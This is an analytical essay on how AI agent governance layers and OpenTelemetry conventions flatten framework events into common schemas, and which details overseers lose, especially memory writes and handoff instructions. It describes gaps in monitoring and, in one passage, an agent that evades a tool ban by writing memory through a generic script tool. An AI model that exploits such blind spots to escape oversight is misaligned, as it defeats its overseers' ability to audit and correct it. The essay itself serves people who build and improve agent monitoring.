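# What gets lost when oversight puts different agent frameworks into one schema

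## Agent frameworks, adapters and the common record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. These actions might include searching a database, sending an email or running a script. The software returns the result of each action to the model, which then selects the next one, until the task is finished. Few organisations write this software themselves. Most use an agent framework, which is software that runs a language model in a loop with tools, memory and sometimes other agents. Well-known examples include LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

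When teams in one organisation choose different frameworks, the people who supervise the agents have to work with several kinds of record. Organisations often translate these records into one format so that a single set of rules, dashboards and audits can cover every agent. The shared format has a smaller vocabulary, so translation leaves out details, and supervisors may badly need some of them, such as what an agent stored for later use, why it passed a task to another agent, or what a script did after it started.

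### What counts as one action

At each turn of the loop, a framework sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Most frameworks share this loop but divide it up differently.

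In LangGraph, the developer defines the application as a graph, and the natural unit is a step, in which execution enters a node, the node's code runs, and execution moves on. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, treats a system as several agents that send each other messages. CrewAI organises work by role and task. The sample crew in Microsoft's tutorial *Wrapping AI Frameworks with Governance* has a researcher and a writer, each with a stated goal. The researcher's task has a description and an expected output, a 500-word summary. The OpenAI Agents SDK adds little to the basic agent loop, and its typical unit is a function call. In smolagents, from Hugging Face, one type of agent writes a block of Python code as its action, and a single block may contain many tool calls.

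A native event is an agent's action as the agent's own framework represents it. The same action can therefore produce quite different native events in different frameworks. For example, asking another agent for help may be a move to a new node in LangGraph, a message in AutoGen, and one line within a program in smolagents.

### From native event to common record

A governance layer is software that sits above several agent frameworks, applies one set of rules to their agents, and keeps one log. It does not run the agents. In a sample loan assistant that Microsoft (2026) published in May, the agent keeps its tools and orchestration, and the governance layer adds policy checks, limits on which tools the agent may use, and an audit trail.

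The layer translates native events into a single record format, its common schema. Each framework needs an adapter, the code that observes that framework and translates its events. An adapter gets its information at a hook, a point where the framework lets outside code observe or stop an agent's actions. A hook that fires before a tool call can prevent the call, while one that fires afterwards can only report it.

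In software monitoring, a trace is the record of one whole run, and a span is the record of one timed operation within it, such as a tool call. Spans from different sources are comparable only if their fields match. If one program stores a tool's name under `tool` and another under `function_name`, a search on either field misses the other program's calls. A semantic convention is an agreed name and meaning for such a field. OpenTelemetry, an open framework for traces, metrics and logs, publishes semantic conventions for generative AI.

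The overseer uses the record to judge an agent's conduct, and may be an operator, a security team, an auditor, a regulator or an automated monitor. In November 2026 Microsoft listed some of the questions that arise once agents spread across a company, including which agents, models and tools are running and whether a particular agent may call a particular tool.

A common schema can be very small. Butterflow, a minor independent project for testing agents, has fourteen event types, such as `ToolCalled` and `StateUpdated`. Its mapping rules show how much judgement goes into an adapter. They turn both entry into a LangGraph node and a hand-off between AutoGen agents into `AgentSelected`, although the schema also has an `AgentDelegated` event for work that one agent gives to another. CrewAI tasks become `AgentDelegated`. Data that fits no standard field goes into a field named `raw`, which Butterflow's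 tests must ignore.

### Microsoft's adapter contract

The Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source governance layer that Microsoft released on 2 April 2026. In the launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft promised that developers would not have to rewrite their agents, because each integration attaches to extension points that the framework already has. Without a shared layer, a company that relies on each framework's own guardrails has no single place for its security team to write or audit the rules, and it must rewrite the same policy for every framework, as Microsoft pointed out when it introduced a newer policy module for the toolkit.

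Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) gives the rules for adapters and describes ten of them. All ten inherit the same checks from one base class, a shared template, but they differ in how they attach to their frameworks.

| Framework | Hook | What reaches the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | middleware | tool calls and model calls |
| CrewAI | four global hooks | the start and end of each tool call and model call |
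| AutoGen | intervention handler | direct messages, broadcasts and responses |
| OpenAI Assistants | proxy around the programming interface | threads, messages and runs |
| Anthropic Messages API | message hook | each request to the model |
| Google ADK | plugin | the start and end of tool calls and of agents' turns |
| Semantic Kernel | function filter | function calls |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | run hooks | the start and end of agents' turns and tool calls; handoffs |
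| PydanticAI | capability | tool calls |
| smolagents | step callback | each step, once it has finished |

The last column sets a ceiling on the record. The PydanticAI hook delivers tool calls, so nothing else that a PydanticAI agent does can reach the log by that route, however rich the common schema is. (Microsoft's tutorial puts the number of built-in adapters at 22. It still teaches an older method, in which the adapter wraps the whole agent object, and which the contract keeps working but deprecates in favour of native hooks.)

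Before an action goes ahead, the base class runs up to six checks in a fixed order. It first consults the policy engine, which evaluates written rules, if the organisation has set one up. It then checks the number of calls so far and the elapsed time against limits, which default to ten calls and 300 seconds. Next, it searches the input for forbidden text, checks whether the policy requires human approval, and compares any confidence score with a threshold. Any failed check blocks the action. An error in the policy engine also blocks it, which engineers call failing closed. After the action, the base class adds one to the call count and can flag an output that differs greatly from the first output of the session.

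For tool calls Microsoft defines a vendor-neutral request with five fields:

- `tool_name`, the tool that the agent wants to use
- `arguments`, the values it wants to pass to the tool
- `call_id`, an identifier for this call
- `agent_id`, the agent making the call
- `metadata`, a free space for details specific to one framework, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the tool's code

Only the first two fields are required; the others may stay empty. Because the record is uniform, the security team can write a single rule that blocks every call to a tool named `delete_record`, whether the call began as a LangChain tool invocation or as a message in AutoGen.

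The policy engine receives a slightly different description: the agent's identifier, the tool's name and arguments, and an action type. By default the action type is `tool_call`, `model_call` or `handoff`, where a handoff means that one agent passes a task, with some context and authority, to another. Code execution and memory writes (storing information that the same agent or another can read in a later step or session) have no types of their own, so they reach the engine under one of these three types or not at all. Microsoft recommends that adapters add fields specific to their framework, but a rule that depends on such a field works only where an adapter supplies it, so each addition reduces the portability that justified the common format.

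The contract is a draft, labelled version 1.0 and dated 28 July 2025, although Microsoft's *Releases*, the toolkit's version history, lists its publication under version 3.6.0, of May 2026. The notes for later releases, up to version 4.1.0 of 9 June 2026, mention no successor. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, found that the whole toolkit was still in public preview and could cite no production deployments. The contract is therefore good evidence of how a large vendor thinks a common schema should look, but weaker evidence of how companies' logs look today.

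Its policy engine is also due to change. Version 5.0 of the toolkit takes its policy layer from Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which defines eight points in an agent's run at which the surrounding software asks for a verdict: at startup, on input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on output and at shutdown. None of the eight is specific to memory or to handoffs. (A separate project with the same initials, OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, has a similar aim, to make controls portable across frameworks through standard hooks.)

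### Deciding beforehand and reconstructing afterwards

A common schema has two uses, deciding whether to allow an act before it happens and reconstructing the act afterwards, and they call for different designs. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) lists policy, control, visibility and proof as the four functions of Microsoft's wider governance architecture. Control belongs to the first use, while visibility and proof belong mostly to the second.

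The agent waits for each decision, so decisions have to be fast. Microsoft says 99% of the toolkit's checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond. A short, fixed description of the act helps keep checks fast and predictable, and it is enough for many rules. To enforce a ban on one tool, for example, the engine needs only the tool's name. Other rules depend on earlier events. In an example from Microsoft, an access token for the chat service Slack is harmless while an agent posts meeting summaries but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Under the Agent Control Specification, the engine keeps no memory between calls, so the host (the software that runs the agent) must include the relevant history in each snapshot it submits. If the host leaves out the confidential document, the engine will evaluate the Slack message as though the agent had never read it.

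Reconstruction doesn't have to be fast, but nobody knows in advance which details it will need. An investigator may want to link events that were each unremarkable. According to Rubinlake, the toolkit's own list of limitations includes its failure to connect a permitted database query with a permitted Slack message that follows it, even when the two together carry data out of the company. An overseer could connect them later if the log holds the content of both.

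The record an overseer gets often omits information that was used to make the decision. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* requires a complete snapshot for the decision, but by default its telemetry omits tool arguments and model output to keep secrets and personal data out of the logs. Suppose a policy forbids emails to outside recipients, and the engine checks an address and blocks the email. The default telemetry then contains the refusal, the policy's identifier and perhaps a reason code, but the overseer can't see the address unless the host has stored it somewhere else.

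The smolagents hook in the table above fires after each step, so it is useful for reconstructing what the agent did but too late to stop anything within that step.

### One task in two frameworks

To illustrate the translation, suppose a company uses two agents to maintain its list of suppliers. The intake agent reads a supplier's web page and finds a new bank account number. It saves a note of the change, then passes the case to the payments agent with a request to confirm the account by telephone before using it. The payments agent runs a script, `update_supplier.py`.

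Suppose the company has built this twice. In the OpenAI Agents SDK version, reading the page, saving the note and running the script are all tool calls. In the AutoGen version, a separate agent holds the tools for web pages and scripts, so a tool call is sent as a message, while the intake agent's own code writes the note directly to its memory. The common records below use the contract's default action types and include everything a careful adapter could put in the default fields.

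| Step | Native event, OpenAI Agents SDK | Common record | Native event, AutoGen | Common record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the page | tool `fetch_page` starts | `tool_call`: intake, `fetch_page`, page address | function-call message to the tool agent | `tool_call`: intake, `fetch_page`, page address |
| Save the note | tool `save_note` starts | `tool_call`: intake, `save_note`, text of the note | the agent's code adds the note to memory; no message | none |
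| Pass on the case | handoff from intake to payments | `handoff`: intake | message from intake to payments, with the request to telephone first | `handoff`: intake, if the adapter recognises the message as a handoff |
| Run the script | tool `run_script` starts | `tool_call`: payments, `run_script`, `update_supplier.py` | function-call message to the tool agent | `tool_call`: payments, `run_script`, `update_supplier.py` |

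The common schema works as its designers intended for the web page and the script. Two different native events produce the same record, and one rule against `run_script` would stop both versions of the payments agent.

The note is a worse case. Both intake agents stored the same sentence, but the AutoGen log omits it because only the other team made `save_note` a tool. An overseer who compares the two logs without knowing this could conclude that the AutoGen agent stored nothing.

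Both handoffs leave a record, but the default fields don't include the request to telephone first, or even the name of the receiving agent. If the payments agent skips the call and the money goes to a fraudster, the log will show that intake handed something over and that payments then ran a script, but not that payments was told to check or which account number the script wrote into the supplier list.

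## What it means for a schema to lose information

Suppose the intake agent in the supplier example had never asked the payments agent to telephone. The payments agent would still have run `update_supplier.py`, and the default fields would have produced the same log. An investigator therefore can't tell from the log whether the payments agent ignored an instruction, but an accountant counting the payments agent's tool calls will still get the right number.

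### Loss relative to a question

A schema loses what an overseer needs when two runs with different answers to the overseer's question produce the same record. To put this in symbols, let r be a run, T(r) the common record that the adapter makes from it, and q(r) the true answer to a question about the run. The record is adequate for q if, for every pair of possible runs r and r′,

T(r) = T(r′) implies q(r) = q(r′).

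A single pair of runs that breaks this rule proves a loss.

Database theorists call the same condition determinacy. A view shows part of a database, and a set of views determines a query if any two databases with the same views give the same answer to it. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) gives an equivalent definition, in which some function computes the answer from the views alone. It also gives an example where determinacy fails, in which a database with one node and no links and a database with a path of two links both produce an empty view but give different answers to the query.

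No algorithm can decide determinacy for every combination of views and queries, even within a basic class called conjunctive queries. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024) identifies a case that can be decided, in which each view keeps only certain rows and columns of a table, much as a simple adapter does. The result excludes queries that join a table to itself, which many investigative questions require, such as whether a database read came before a Slack message in the same log. In practice, engineers can look for counterexamples by changing one native event so that the answer changes, running the adapter on both versions and checking whether the resulting records differ.

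A schema that works for one purpose may not work for another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, describe an agent's run as a graph with nine types of link, such as one item supporting another or a step using a document. They chose these types to serve six purposes, including audit and debugging, and acknowledge that cost accounting would need other types. They also define a reduced view that keeps the links between claims and evidence. Two runs that reach the same claims from the same evidence, but with different tools or agents, have the same reduced view. In their worked example, the reduced view keeps 7 of 20 links and adds 4 that mark possible sources of content. A reader can still check whether evidence supported the final answer, but the reduced view omits the link that shows what shaped the tool call.

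*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applies seven questions to sample records in six formats, including those of LangSmith, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenTelemetry.

| Question about the agent's decision | Sample records that fully answer it, out of six |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 6 |
| What inputs did it have? | 5 |
| Who was the operator? | 5 |
| What was the agent authorised to do? | 5 |
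| Which policy applied? | 3 |
| What state did the action leave behind? | 3 |
| What reasoning led to the action? | 0 |

The overall completeness scores ran from 42.9% to 85.7%. They can't be used to rank the formats, because Solozobov used one hand-made sample for each, and the results also depend on the adapters in Solozobov's own software. The differences between the rows are more useful. Every sample showed what the agent did, but half had nothing on the policy behind it, which a single completeness score doesn't show.

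### Six causes of loss

If replacing the schema with one that copies every native event whole would restore a missing detail, the schema caused the loss.

The simplest way a schema can lose information is by having no field for a detail the adapter receives, such as the name of the agent taking over in a handoff. LayerLens, a company that sells software for evaluating agents, calls its translation "lossy by design". Its *Introducing Stratix Adapters* describes a schema with six content fields (agent, action type, input, output, time and metadata) and two identifiers that link events. Framework-specific fields that match none of the six are left out, so scoring rules that relied on them can no longer use them.

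A missing field can make a question unanswerable even when the log contains every action. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove this for delegations, which are lasting grants of authority from a user or service to an agent. Their example is an agent that holds two delegations at once. Its log contains six actions, in which it reads from Google Drive, Slack, Drive again and Confluence, then posts to Slack and writes to Drive. Each entry records a tool, a resource and a trace identifier, but not the delegation under which the agent acted.

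The example needs a small repair because its two assignments, which are meant to differ, both give the same three Drive actions to the first delegation. Moving the second Drive read fixes this. It could belong to the delegation that wrote to Drive or to the one that posted to Slack. The log is the same either way, but only in the second case did the delegation that posted to Slack also read that file. The general result still holds because nothing in the log depends on the delegation.

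Distinct events can also share one label. Butterflow's `AgentSelected`, for example, covers both a LangGraph step and an AutoGen handoff. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has eight predefined operation names, one of which, `execute_tool`, covers saving a note, running a script and sending an email. The project has since added memory operations, but Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it had not officially released the new conventions by 21 August.

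A label can also hide differences in meaning between sources. *CSTS* (2026), a paper on security telemetry, says that shared formats reduce differences in syntax without guaranteeing stable meaning. LayerLens acknowledges this limit in its own product. A single automated judge can score both a LangChain agent and a CrewAI agent, but the scores are comparable only if the underlying events mean the same thing.

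A schema that copied native events whole would fix both the missing field and the shared label. It would help less when a detail is in a free-form field that no rule reads. Suppose an adapter puts `shared_memory: true` in the `metadata` field of Microsoft's tool-call request, but the security team's rule checks only `tool_name`. An investigator can find the detail later in the stored record, but the rule treats shared and private notes alike. For that rule, T(r) is only the part of the record that it reads.

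The schema's designers share the blame with whoever wrote the rule, because they didn't agree on a name for the detail. A related problem is that software may drop an optional attribute it doesn't recognise or fill in a default, which is why Wang, Zhang and colleagues prefer explicit labels. The form of the data matters too. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging system of the same name that turns structured values into text when export requires it. A rule that looks for a `recipient` field will then miss the recipient unless it first parses the text.

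The other three causes would remain under any schema. An adapter can't translate an event it never received, such as the note that the AutoGen agent's own code wrote to memory. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that applications often run tools directly, and it encourages but doesn't require developers to add records by hand for calls that automatic instrumentation misses.

Sometimes the field exists but the operator has left content capture off. OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since they are often large and sensitive, and it makes tool arguments and results optional. Under those defaults, a call to `save_note` appears in the trace without the text of the note. The operator can change the setting, so the schema isn't the direct cause of the loss, though its publishers chose the default. Partial capture can also lose information, as when AgentTrace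 logs summaries of arguments and results and two notes with the same summary look identical.

Finally, a complete record may never arrive. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, and storage services limit the size of what they accept. Solozobov mentions that LangSmith has a limit of 25,000 runs (its word for single operations) per trace. When AgentTrace can't export an event, it writes the event to a local file, so the record stays on the agent's machine and is missing from the central log. Audit events can get lost in transit in the same way.

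These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards, because each can leave the same blank. If a log contains no memory write, perhaps the agent wrote nothing, perhaps the hook missed it, or perhaps the export failed. Mishra and Sharad make this point about their own subject: simply adding a delegation identifier to telemetry leaves "not delegated" looking the same as "telemetry missing". A blank can even become a number. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) compares a LangChain agent with one built on Google ADK and lists the latter's cost as zero, because its runs returned too little pricing information for an estimate. The paper explains the zero in its text, but someone who saw only the table might think the agent was free to run. (Token counts can mislead even when they are present, if two sources include different things in them.)

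### Why analysis cannot restore what translation removed

Processing data can preserve or destroy information about a question, but it can't create any. This result from information theory, called the data processing inequality, limits how well any analyst, even a powerful AI monitor, can work out the missing details from the common record.

Let Q be the answer to the overseer's question, C the common record, and D anything computed from C, such as a dashboard, a risk score or a monitor's verdict. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average, in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If D depends on the run only through C, then

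I(Q; D) ≤ I(Q; C).

The two sides are equal when D retains everything in C that bears on Q. The same reasoning applies to the earlier translation step. If the adapter makes C from the native events N alone, then I(Q; C) ≤ I(Q; N).

Most monitors probably fall well short of the limit, so investing in better analysis still makes sense. But no monitor can exceed the limit, even if it makes random choices. If ignored and missing instructions leave identical records, a monitor that reads only those records can't tell the two cases apart, and any difference in how it treats them is due to chance.

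The inequality applies only when D depends on the run through C alone. An investigator who opens the agent's memory store, questions the developer or obtains the bank's records has a second source of evidence and is no longer limited to what C contains. Keeping the raw native record helps for the same reason. General knowledge of how agents behave helps an analyst interpret C and make sensible guesses, but it adds no new evidence about the run.

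Measurements of a translated record can miss differences in how agents behave. In a comparison of LangChain with Google ADK, each agent planned a course of study in three runs. The researchers calculated the entropy of the agents' actions, a measure of their variety, and got 2.322 bits for both frameworks. The values matched because both sets of runs had passed through the same five-step planning trace, and five different steps that each occur once always give log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits. The agents could have behaved quite differently within a step without changing this result. The paper concludes only that the chosen schema exposes the same high-level plan in both.

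### A worked calculation

Entropy also gives a way to measure how much a label loses. For an event type with probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is the average number of bits needed to identify the type. Suppose that 70% of native events are tool calls, and that memory writes, handoffs and code runs make up 10% each. Then

H(native type) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × (0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.997 ≈ 1.36 bits.

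Now suppose the adapter labels handoffs correctly and calls everything else a tool call. The common record has two labels, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, so

H(common label) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The translation has removed about 0.89 bits per event, or 65% of the original entropy. This figure alone doesn't determine what an overseer can find out, because that depends on the question being asked.

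Take the question of whether a given event was a memory write. The answer is yes for 10% of events, so it takes 0.469 bits to settle. (This equals the entropy of the common label only because both are splits of 90 to 10.) If the label is "handoff", the overseer knows that the event was not a memory write. If it is "tool call", the chance of a memory write is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one in nine, and a one-in-nine question has an entropy of 0.503 bits. The uncertainty that remains on average is 0.9 × 0.503 = 0.453 bits. The label has therefore supplied

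0.469 − 0.453 ≈ 0.016 bits,

about 3% of what the overseer needed.

In a log of 1,000 events, the overseer would see 900 events labeled as tool calls, 100 of which were memory writes. The label raises the probability that an event is a memory write from 10% to 11.1%. The best guess for every event is still that it isn't a memory write, which is right 90% of the time with or without the label and finds none of the 100 writes.

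The same label supplies all 0.469 bits of information about whether an event was a handoff, so a team that only wanted to count handoffs could use this schema without losing anything.

The calculation treats each event separately and assumes the overseer sees only its label. The order of events might also help, for example if memory writes always followed web searches. Bits also measure uncertainty, not harm. If only one event in 1,000 were a memory write, the uncertainty about whether an event was a memory write would average about 0.011 bits. A schema that hid that write would lose little information on average, even if it were the only event that mattered, for example because it stored a fraudster's account number.

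### When selection is harmless

All records are selective, including native logs. None of Solozobov's six samples exposed the model's reasoning, and that gap would exist without a common schema. A schema can only be as good as the native events, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to match reality.

A record can also be designed to leave information out. *Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (2020) studies how to build database views that answer a chosen query while revealing as little else as possible. For example, a billing department may need to know how many model calls a team made but have no right to read the prompts. LayerLens removes framework-identifying information from what its judges read, so that the same judge can assess agents from any framework. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding fields to the shared OpenTelemetry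 vocabulary only where needed, because every custom field adds translation work for collectors, tests and later systems.

So the objection holds when people know the question in advance and the record passes the test for it, as with counting handoffs. It is much weaker for investigations, whose questions usually arise after something has gone wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions don't require enough information to reconstruct an application's state, so an investigator can't count on a trace that follows those conventions to supply what the record lacks.

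A schema also fails when it keeps different information from different frameworks and the overseer doesn't know. It can then be adequate for answering a question in one framework but not in another, as with the intake agent's note. If the selection is documented, readers at least know which comparisons to avoid.

### When tool names and arguments restore the distinction

A more practical objection is that the worked example gives the overseer too little information. Real records usually contain more than a label, and if a "tool call" record includes the tool name `save_note`, the overseer can tell that it was a memory write. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the name is part of the common record and so increases I(Q; C). If every memory write uses a tool that does nothing else, and every record includes the tool's name, the name restores the full 0.469 bits.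 This is the case in the OpenAI version of the supplier example.

Each of those conditions can fail. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the tool's name but doesn't require it. Teams also choose their own tool names, so one agent may use `save_note`, another `remember` and a third `kv_put`. A rule can cover all three only with a list of names, which amounts to a second schema outside the first, and someone must update that list whenever a team adds a tool.

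The name of a general-purpose tool such as `run_script` or `query_database` doesn't show whether a call reads, writes or deletes. The arguments may show this if they contain the full database command, but not if they contain only a file name like `update_supplier.py`, or if the operator has left argument capture off. The AutoGen note involved no tool call, so it has no tool name or arguments to check.

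The same arithmetic shows the effect of partial coverage. Suppose half of the memory writes use clearly named tools and the other half use general ones that the record doesn't distinguish from other tool calls. Of every 1,000 events, the overseer can identify 50 memory writes with certainty and rule out the 100 handoffs. The remaining 850 events contain the other 50 writes, about one in 17. The record then supplies roughly 0.19 of the 0.469 bits needed to answer the question, which is twelve times as much as the bare label supplies but still less than half.

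Those figures assume that the unnamed half is otherwise ordinary. If an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid a rule, can choose which tool to use, the writes that matter most may be concentrated in that half. A rule that blocks `save_note` doesn't stop an agent from writing the same sentence to the same file with `run_script`.

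## Memory writes

An agent's memory might be just a list of recent messages, or it might be a database that all of a department's agents share. A bad entry may do no harm until long after the agent wrote it.

### Where agents keep information

The most basic form of memory is conversation state, the messages and tool results that a framework sends back to the model at every turn. It normally disappears when the session ends, although a framework can save and reload it. Agents also keep notes in ordinary files, often in a directory they read when they start work.

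A vector store holds each piece of text together with a list of numbers representing its meaning. When the agent asks a question, the store returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. Because texts are matched by similarity rather than looked up by name, it's hard to predict which later questions will bring up a particular text. Databases and key-value stores are more predictable because the agent looks up an exact row or key. Services such as Mem0 and Zep manage storage for the agent. Several agents or users can share any of these stores, so one agent can build on another's mistake.

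*Memory tracing*, a guide from Latitude, which sells monitoring software for agents, uses "memory" only for state that an agent saves and reloads across separate interactions. This excludes the conversation history within a request, which ordinary tracing already captures. The distinction matters to an overseer because a mistake contained in one session usually leaves its cause and effect in the same trace.

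### When the cause is in an older trace

Suppose that on 3 March the intake agent in the supplier example reads a web page that a fraudster has altered, then saves its note, with a new account number for the supplier, to a shared store. On 24 March a payments agent starts a new session, looks up the supplier, finds the note and pays an invoice. The trace for 24 March contains a lookup and a payment, both of which the agent does every day. The altered web page appears only in the trace for 3 March, which contains no payment.

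To connect the two, an investigator needs to know what the note said, where its content came from, who could read it, how long it would last and which later steps used it. The source matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The payments agent acted on the note, but the note was not evidence that the account belonged to the supplier.

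Sampling makes the investigation harder. If a monitoring system keeps a random 10% of traces, choosing each independently, it has only a 1% chance of keeping the traces of both sessions (0.1 × 0.1). If the company always keeps traces that include a payment, it will have the second session's trace but still only a 10% chance of having the first. Retention periods can also leave the first trace missing, because a note may last longer than the trace of the session that created it.

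An investigator could skip the traces and open the memory store, which works if the note is still there. But many stores keep only the latest version of a record, so a later write can replace the fraudulent number before anyone looks, and a deletion removes it. A log of writes is then the only remaining evidence of what the payments agent read.

Little research has measured how often existing logs would let someone trace a bad memory from its source to its consequences. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for tracing agents and found none that tests the complete chain.

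### The LangChain adapter

Microsoft's toolkit once had a direct way to see some memory writes in LangChain. Its adapter could replace the `memory.save_context` method with its own version, which checked the text before passing it on and logged memory writes separately. Microsoft calls this technique, and similar interception of tools and sub-agents, "deep hooks", and now labels them legacy in its adapter contract.

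The recommended route is middleware, code that LangChain calls at set points. The contract lists two points for the toolkit's middleware, `wrap_tool_call` and `wrap_model_call`, and neither is specific to memory. The `deep_hooks_enabled` setting is on by default, but under the contract the hooks take effect only when a developer also calls the older `wrap()` function. A team can therefore adopt the middleware, leave the setting on and still not intercept memory writes.

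The GitHub contributor miyannishar (2026) added the middleware in *feat(langchain): implement native GovernanceMiddleware via AgentMiddleware*, which was merged on 30 April, to replace "fragile proxy-based wrapping". Replacing a framework's methods while it runs can fail whenever the framework's developers rename or reorganise them, whereas LangChain officially supports middleware. The change also added checks on model calls that the old wrapping couldn't perform. Its 39 new tests cover tool calls, model calls, the deprecation warnings and compatibility with the old wrapping, but the change's description doesn't mention memory.

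According to Microsoft's tutorial, which still teaches the older route, developers will get logs of memory writes for both LangChain and CrewAI. A developer who follows the tutorial may therefore get a fuller record of memory than one who follows the newer instructions.

When a LangChain agent saves a note by calling a tool, `wrap_tool_call` fires, and the toolkit can scan the note and block the call. The middleware misses writes made by the application's own code, such as a function that saves a summary after each conversation. If the application later includes that summary in the model's input, `wrap_model_call` scans it with the other incoming messages, but nothing marks it as a memory or identifies the session that produced it.

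Even the deep hooks would probably have let the fraudulent note through. They covered only `save_context`, which the tutorial describes as writing to conversation memory, so code that wrote straight to a file or a vector store would have bypassed them. The contract's built-in patterns detect US Social Security numbers, email addresses and credentials such as passwords, but not a false bank account number. The security team would have had to add its own pattern to catch that. If the note had gone through `save_context`, though, the hooks would have added an entry to the memory log.

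By contrast, the adapter for Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft framework, includes a list called `memory_operations` in its session data. Microsoft describes the list as an audit log of memory saves and searches. The contract doesn't specify whether the recommended filter or the deprecated wrapper fills it. The list is specific to this adapter. The minimum audit entry for all adapters has a time, an event type, a tool name, a decision and a reason, but no field for a memory store or record. A security team that wants to compare memory use in Semantic Kernel and LangChain would have to work outside the common format.

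### How OpenTelemetry came to cover memory

OpenTelemetry's conventions had no name for a memory operation until 2026. *Gen AI*, the list of fields in the project's main repository, still has no memory operation among its nine predefined ones, so a note saved through a tool appears only as `execute_tool`. The list also has a tool type called `datastore`, but it covers both querying data and updating knowledge, so it doesn't separate reading from writing.

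In February 2026 developers were working on a proposal with three memory operations: search, update and delete. In *feat*, the contributor nagkumar91 (2026) drafted code to apply it to Mem0. The draft wraps six Mem0 methods and maps them as follows.

| Mem0 method | Effect | Operation in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| `add` | stores new information | `update_memory` |
| `update` | changes an existing record | `update_memory` |
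| `delete` | removes one record | `delete_memory` |
| `delete_all` | removes many records | `delete_memory` |
| `search` | finds records that match a query | `search_memory` |
| `get_all` | lists records | `search_memory` |

If an agent used all six methods equally often, the operation name would lose exactly one bit of information per call (log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1). For the supplier's account number, that bit shows whether the agent added a number where there was none or replaced a correct one.

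A later version of the draft restored the distinction with an extra field, set to `merge` for `add` and `overwrite` for `update`. That field was removed after reviewers asked for a smaller proposal, and nagkumar91 cut the Mem0 code back to the five fields that remained. The store and record identifiers were required only under certain conditions, and the record's content, the search text and the number of results were optional.

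The investigator could have answered several questions from the fields that the proposal postponed, which included the memory's scope (whether it belonged to a user, an agent or a session), its expiry date, and the identifiers of the agent and conversation involved. Postponing these fields made the proposal easier to agree on and avoided fixing definitions before anyone had much experience of using them. But the first version would record little about who could read a memory or how long it would last.

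The same draft shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as memory. In LangChain a retriever is a general component for fetching documents, and it may search an agent's memories or a company's product manuals. The code at first labelled every retriever's work `search_memory`. A revision changed the default to `retrieval` and used the memory label only where the developer had marked the source as memory. This prevents false positives, but an unmarked memory store now looks like any other collection of documents. (The contributor later moved the LangChain work out of the draft.)

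The conventions for generative AI then moved to their own repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. In August, Wang listed memory operations among the repository's contents.

### What the current convention records

According to Latitude, the convention had seven operations by July. Four were for creating, updating, deleting and searching records, and two were for creating and deleting a whole store. The seventh, `upsert_memory`, is for software that creates or updates a record without choosing which. Separating `create_memory` from `update_memory` fixes the ambiguity in the Mem0 draft, provided the instrumentation uses the new names.

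Only the operation name is required, so a span can contain just `update_memory` without showing which agent made the change, which store it changed or what the change was. The next table compares a span that has store and record identifiers with one that also has the optional content field.

| What the investigator needs | Identifiers only | Identifiers and content |
|---|---|---|
| What the note said | no | yes |
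| Where its content came from | only by inference from earlier steps in the trace | the same, with text to compare against those steps |
| Who could read it | only if store names follow a clear rule | the same |
| How long it would last | only if a later deletion appears | the same |
| Which later steps used it | searches appear, but perhaps not the records they returned | searches appear with the records they returned |

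The content field matters most for the first and last rows. Latitude describes one optional field that holds both the identifiers and the text of the notes a search returns. An operator who leaves out this field to protect privacy also loses the link between the payments agent's search and the note it found. Sending only the identifiers would keep the link, but the operator would need to check whether the instrumentation allows it.

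Even a complete record of searches shows only what an agent received. The model may not have used the note, or may have reached the same decision without it. To show that the note changed the payment, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a payment to an account number that appeared only in the note.

The schema has no field for the source of the note. If the intake agent fetched one web page and then wrote the note, an investigator can easily guess that the note came from that page. If the agent read twenty pages and three emails first, the order of events barely narrows the possibilities, and the investigator has to search every page and email for the account number.

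To show who could read a note, Latitude recommends giving two operations the same store identifier if the second should be able to read what the first wrote, and different identifiers if it shouldn't. Memory that is private to one user would then get its own store. This works well when developers follow it, but they choose the identifier themselves, so it reflects the access they intended, and the store's real permissions may allow more.

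### What a good memory log can do

When the fields are filled in, the result is far more useful than a list of tool calls. Latitude's *Memory* describes a page that records each write the way version control records a change to code. For each record, the page shows every version, what changed between versions, and the user and session behind each change. It also lists each time an agent retrieved the record and the search that found it. In the supplier case, an investigator could start from the fraudulent number, find the write of 3 March and open the trace that contains the web page.

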